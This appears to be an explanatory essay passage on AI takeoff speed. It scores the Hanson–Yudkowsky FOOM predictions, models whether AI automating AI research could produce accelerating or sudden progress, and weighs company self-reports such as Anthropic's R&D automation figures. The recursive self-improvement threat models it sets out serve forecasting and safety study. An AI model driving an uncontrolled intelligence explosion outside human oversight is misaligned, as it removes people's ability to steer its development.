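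These studies all measure how much a new design helped, not how complicated it was. The transformer helped enormously even though it is fairly simple, and some of the very complicated software that keeps thousands of chips busy has no effect on what the model learns. Still, the studies make it hard to argue that language models improved mainly because their designs became more elaborate.

### Simple designs and the mechanisms they learn

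A trained model can still be very complicated. Every layer of a transformer starts with the same basic design and random parameters, and training gives different parts different jobs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a way to separate a trained language model's parameters into components and trace how they work together. This method divided the attention layers into specialised units that nobody had designed. According to the paper, language models solve tasks with algorithms that people do not yet know how to design.

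These units are modules in Hanson's sense, but they are learned in training. So measuring how complicated the strongest AI systems are, as Hanson suggests, would give opposite answers for the trained model and the code that produced it.

### Scoring the 2008 predictions

The 2023 post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* went through about 700 pages of the old debate and judged the predictions that later events could test. It concluded that Hanson had probably done slightly better.

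| Prediction, stated as Yudkowsky's position | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky was right |
| AI will come before brain emulation | Yudkowsky looks right so far |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson was right |
| Improvements in one AI project will not help others much | Hanson was right |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson was right |
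| Human knowledge matters little with the right architecture | Unclear |
| Simple architectures will work across many fields | Unclear, because Yudkowsky may not have predicted it |

The conclusion about computing power is the most secure. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person. The author argues that anyone who believed him would have been astonished by how much the next decade's progress depended on larger computers. A commenter objected that algorithms were improving faster than computing was getting cheaper. The author replied that people were also spending far more on computing. Between 2012 and 2020, algorithms became about 44 times as efficient at a standard image-recognition task, while the computing used in a large training run grew more than 10,000-fold.

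It is less clear whether AI systems can exchange knowledge. Developers can connect a language model to an image model, and can sometimes combine two models by averaging their parameters. But commenters pointed out that averaging language models works only if they share the early part of their training, and that companies usually train new models from scratch. Training one model to copy another's answers works more widely, but it resembles teaching more than exchanging parts of a mind.

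The author found architecture and content hardest to judge. AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge, but DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II was first trained on human games. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. According to the post, a paper on Google's PaLM 2 model lists 18 people as working on data, more than it lists for architecture. If language models are a better guide to general intelligence than Go programs, this evidence favours Hanson.

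Yudkowsky later claimed credit for expecting simple designs to generalise, and said Hanson's view implied that nothing like GPT-3 should exist. The author searched the debate for a clear prediction of this kind but found none. Yudkowsky had said that only a few insights were missing, which suggests a simple design but does not quite imply one. A rocket, for example, depends on a few physical principles but has thousands of parts.

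Scoring Hanson's view only on content would still be too generous to him. He had admired Cyc and expected AI to need many specialised kinds of learning, but the content that made language models useful came through one general learning procedure. One commenter judged that Yudkowsky did clearly better on general architectures, and Hanson did clearly better on computing power, heavy investment and large companies selling what they make. That division seems fairer than naming a single winner. The original choice between architecture and content also put too little weight on computing power, which turned out to matter enormously.

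### Four combinations of design and progress

AI's progress so far most closely resembles steady gains from a simple design, if "design" means the model and its learning procedure. People who expect gradual progress can argue that AI has kept improving without deep new insights, so it probably doesn't need any to reach human level and beyond. If such a simple design can do so much, those who expect a fast takeoff can argue, intelligence must have a simple core, and one more insight might lead to even greater capabilities.

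Both arguments are incomplete. Steady progress up to a certain level does not show that the same method will keep working beyond it. A simple core makes a sudden jump likely only if researchers have not yet found that core.

Simplicity and suddenness can occur in any combination, and the main views differ on which combinations to expect.

| Design and progress | Hanson | Christiano | Yudkowsky and Byrnes |
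|---|---|---|---|
| Simple design, steady gains | Unlikely for broadly capable AI | Expected | Allowed until someone finds what is missing |
| Simple design, sudden gains | Very unlikely | Unlikely where many people are working | Expected once someone finds it |
| Complicated design, steady gains | Expected | Allowed | Allowed for AI without the simple core |
| Complicated design, sudden gains | Possible in special cases | Unlikely where many people are working | Possible, but not the main prediction |

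Brain emulation is Hanson's example of the last combination. AlphaGo Zero fits the second combination better than the first if we look only at Go.

The table shows why simple designs and steady gains do little to distinguish fast takeoff from gradual progress. This evidence counts mainly against Hanson's version of the gradual view. As an invented example, suppose someone assigns a probability of 40% to Hanson's version, 40% to Christiano's and 20% to fast takeoff. This person thinks the chance of seeing simple designs and steady gains by now was 20% if Hanson is right, 70% if Christiano is right and 60% if a fast takeoff is coming.

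| View | Before | Chance of the finding | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's gradual view | 40% | 20% | 17% |
| Christiano's gradual view | 40% | 70% | 58% |
| Fast takeoff | 20% | 60% | 25% |

Hanson's version loses more than half its probability, and most of that goes to Christiano's. The probability of a fast takeoff rises only from 20% to 25%. If the same person had started with 10% for Hanson's version and 70% for Christiano's, the probability of a fast takeoff would have fallen slightly, to 19%. So the reader who replied to Hanson in 2017 was right to treat this record as evidence against Hanson's view, but it supports a fast takeoff only for someone who considered Hanson's view the main alternative to one.

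Byrnes thinks AI designs have improved little since the transformer. He estimates that better core learning algorithms have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He infers that once researchers have the right basic idea, they soon get close to the best performance their data and hardware allow. If a new kind of AI replaced language models, it might then go from its first impressive results to superintelligence without years of small improvements. He calls this weak evidence and says his account of language models may be wrong.

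Byrnes's argument answers part of Greenblatt's objection that the first version would be very inefficient, but the comparison leaves out most of what made language models better. The transformer was close to its final form in 2018, but the models built with it were still weak. Making them as capable as they are now took several more years of increases in computing and data and improvements in training methods. Byrnes does not expect brain-like AI to face those delays. The history of language models can't test this part of his forecast, because no one has built a brain-like AI.

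Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention may look unimportant in a small experiment, or even make performance worse, and become valuable only with much more computing. A company could therefore overlook an invention as important as the transformer for years. When somebody ran it at full size, the gain might seem sudden, as the fast-takeoff view predicts. But running it at that size would probably take a company with a very large cluster, which is harder to reconcile with a breakthrough by a small team in a basement.

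## Whether AI research speeds itself up

If AI speeds up AI research, that could be enough to make progress very fast, even if the brain is complicated, nobody invents a new architecture and no single advance is much larger than the last. Yudkowsky's argument from recursion relies on this feedback loop, but Christiano expects one too. Evidence about the loop's strength is therefore more useful for predicting how fast a takeoff would be than whether it would include a jump.

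### A model of the loop

Economists who study the loop usually adapt a standard model of innovation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, such as how efficiently it uses computing power. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers. Leaving out a constant that sets the time scale, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive

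d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 + *m* − *b*)

Here *m* measures how much research gains from better software, and *b* measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *A*^(*m* − *b*), so growth speeds up if *m* is greater than *b* and slows down if *m* is smaller.

If *m* − *b* is 0.2, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, a rise of about 15%. If it is −0.2, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13%. In the table, the first doubling in each case takes 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency.

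| | *m* − *b* = 0.2 | *m* − *b* = 0 | *m* − *b* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.9 months | 4.5 months | 5.2 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 1.1 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| Total for the first ten doublings | 26 months | 45 months | 91 months |

Software becomes about 1,000 times as good in all three columns, but in the last it takes more than seven years.

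In the first column, *A* would reach infinity after just under three years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date, for example if d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*. He also stresses how long each cycle of improvement takes. If each generation of AI takes at least three months to build, *A* stays finite at every date, however large the improvements are. Training runs can now take that long, although developers may be able to keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch.

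The equation also assumes that people no longer do any of the research. As long as they do some of it, Amdahl's law limits the gain. If people still do a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast AI can make research only ten times as fast. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint.

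### Estimates of the returns to research

Growth accelerates when the ratio *m*/*b* is above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated this ratio by comparing software progress with the number of published papers, which they used as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range for language models was 1.07 to 3.21. The other two ranges, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include many values below 1, at which progress would fade.

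Chan and colleagues averaged the results for the three fields to get *m* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01. Because *m* exceeds *b* by 0.39, the growth rate rises by 31% with each doubling. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, AI would be improving ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months.

The ratio *m*/*b* is more certain than *m* or *b*, because when research effort and software both grow steadily, their growth rates determine only the ratio. In the standard model, as Ord describes it, *m* is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If *m* were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, *b* would be 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

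Ho and Whitfill criticize their own data because counting papers in one field leaves out ideas borrowed from others. For example, one language-model technique drew heavily on work in computer vision. Economists developed the growth model for economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and it may not hold when the number of AI researchers grows by orders of magnitude. The model also handles an increase in the number of AIs better than an increase in their intelligence, even though endless copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little.

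Their second estimate used OpenAI's computing budget and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. In logarithmic terms, computing grew by about 1.3 a year and staff by about 0.85. If computing supplies two-thirds of the research input and staff the rest, total input grew by about 1.15 a year, while software efficiency grew by about 1.1. The ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is then about 0.96. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues assumed that research input and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1.

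### Whether computing power limits the loop

Even a ratio well above 1 might not be enough if AI researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

Ho and Whitfill considered a case in which 1% more computing increases research by two-thirds of 1%, and 1% more labour increases it by one-third of 1%. If only labour grows, every ratio falls to a third of its earlier value. The central estimates drop from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the loop fades. Only the very top of the range for language models stays above 1.

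Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour substituted well for computing, so the loop could continue without many more chips. In the second, experiments had to grow along with the largest training runs, and extra researchers achieved almost nothing without extra computing. Whitfill and Wu warn that they had little data on computing or wages.

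The disagreement is largely about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Scaling laws suggest that they sometimes do. But *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and test. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so estimates from years when computing was growing may credit algorithms with gains that depended on that growth. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because they were already planning to use more computing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different algorithms.

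A limit on computing might still allow very fast progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers working with today's chips. Under one assumption about how well labour can replace computing, software would improve at most about 30 times as fast as it does now. This maximum is very sensitive to that assumption. If labour and computing start with equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2^(1/*q*), where *q* is higher the more a shortage of computing holds back research.

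| *q* | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024-fold |
| 0.2 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold |
| 1 | 2-fold |

At 30 times today's pace, a year's progress would take 12 days, which most people would call a fast takeoff. At twice today's pace, it would take six months. Epoch AI, quoted in the post, says it knows of no good estimate of how strongly computing and labour depend on each other. The supply of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and companies can use revenue from better AI to buy more, though that loop is slower.

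### What the companies report

Most direct measurements come from the AI companies. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude does, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude either led or worked closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

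The August figure was the latest available in early October. Anthropic based it on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

The table adds three other measures. The spending figures come from an OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026). All of the figures are self-reported.

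| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI research led by Claude at Anthropic | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Approved code written by AI at Anthropic | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | 2024 level | About 8 times as much, spring 2026 |
| Median daily spending on coding agents per OpenAI researcher | Near $0, February 2026 | About $600, late August 2026 |

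None of these figures measures how fast AI improves. Spending is an input, and engineers can merge far more code without making much more progress. *My picture of the present in AI* argues that AI-written code is generally sloppier and less well understood, though this matters less in research, where most experiments are fairly small and self-contained.

The index may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. A steady gain in ability could push many kinds of work past the threshold for "leads" within a few months. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

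Surveys provide more direct estimates of productivity. Anthropic's staff estimated in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey estimated a factor of 1.4 to 2. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Anthropic estimated that AI would have to raise productivity by about ten times as much as it had observed to double the pace of the company's overall progress, and it did not claim that the pace had doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate, guessing that the pace would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If labour has a weight of one-third, as Ho and Whitfill assume, researchers would have to work eight times as fast to double the pace, and a real fourfold gain would make progress about 1.6 times as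 fast.

Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI notes that the 2024 speed-up in its index roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI's help with research is already enough to keep progress accelerating without more people, chips or data. By their figures, algorithms have to become roughly 15% more efficient to raise a model's score on Epoch's index by one point. With a ratio of 1, the loop sustains itself if that one-point improvement makes research at least 15% more productive.

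Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI helped engineers. If engineers have since become four times as productive, their productivity has risen by an average of 9% per point. For the average to be 15%, they would have to be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore judge that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. Two of them wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that the calculation was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

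An average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the first eight points made engineers only 1.2 times as productive, the other eight must have multiplied their productivity by about 3.3 to reach the fourfold gain. That would be 16% a point, just above the threshold. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and engineers' work is only part of research, so the true recent value may well be lower.

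The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, but the estimates they cite vary. The table keeps their assumption that research input triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Ratio *m*/*b* | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

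In the last row, which uses Epoch's central guess, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research input may be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that AI coding's share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months. We can't tell from the available data whether the loop is above or below the threshold.

### Speed without a jump

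If the loop sustains itself, that will count heavily against Hanson's doubts about runaway growth, but it will do less to decide between Christiano and Yudkowsky. In the model, the pace of progress depends only on how good AI already is, so it changes smoothly. Even with Chan and colleagues' estimate of 0.39 for *m* − *b*, the growth rate rises by only 31% each time software becomes twice as good.

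Smooth progress could still reach the public in large steps. Suppose research ran at ten times its old pace and a company released a model every three months. Each model would bring as much progress as two and a half years did at the old pace. By AI Impacts' method, each release would be a jump of 2.25 years relative to the old trend, but no jump relative to the new one. Ord worries that such large steps would leave society no chance to learn from AI of intermediate power.

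A real jump might occur if AI suddenly became able to do the last research tasks that only people can do. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. If one task held all that labour back and a new model could do it, research might speed up almost at once, unless computing power became the next limit.

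*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a more gradual change, in which each 1% improvement in technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. As that share fell from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%, the limit on the speedup under Amdahl's law would rise smoothly from 10-fold to 20-fold and then 40-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of growth that later stall, because AI will help with some parts of training more than others. If two processes each use half the computing and AI makes one of them need almost no computing, overall efficiency nearly doubles and then stops rising. AI may also get much better at research and other work that computers can check, while improving slowly at everything else. World output might then barely change at first, and Christiano's test could indicate a fast takeoff even though AI's research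 ability had risen smoothly.

Faster progress alone doesn't show that the self-improvement loop has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that more productive research can speed up progress without making the loop self-amplifying, and that self-amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates. It also finds that companies that share improvements can form a self-amplifying loop together when none could alone. A shared loop would make it harder for one project to get far ahead of the others.

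The next table suggests which view various readings would favour. These are inferences from each side's arguments.

| Reading | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The productivity gain per index point rises over several years at several companies | The gradual view |
| The gain goes from far below the threshold to far above it within one or two models, at one company | The fast-takeoff view |
| Progress becomes several times faster, but no model is far above the recent trend | A rapid takeoff, with little evidence of a discontinuity |
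| AI does nearly all the research, but progress hardly speeds up | Hanson's gradual view over Yudkowsky's; Byrnes's jump does not depend on the loop |

Companies could collect more informative measurements than the share of work that AI leads. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.
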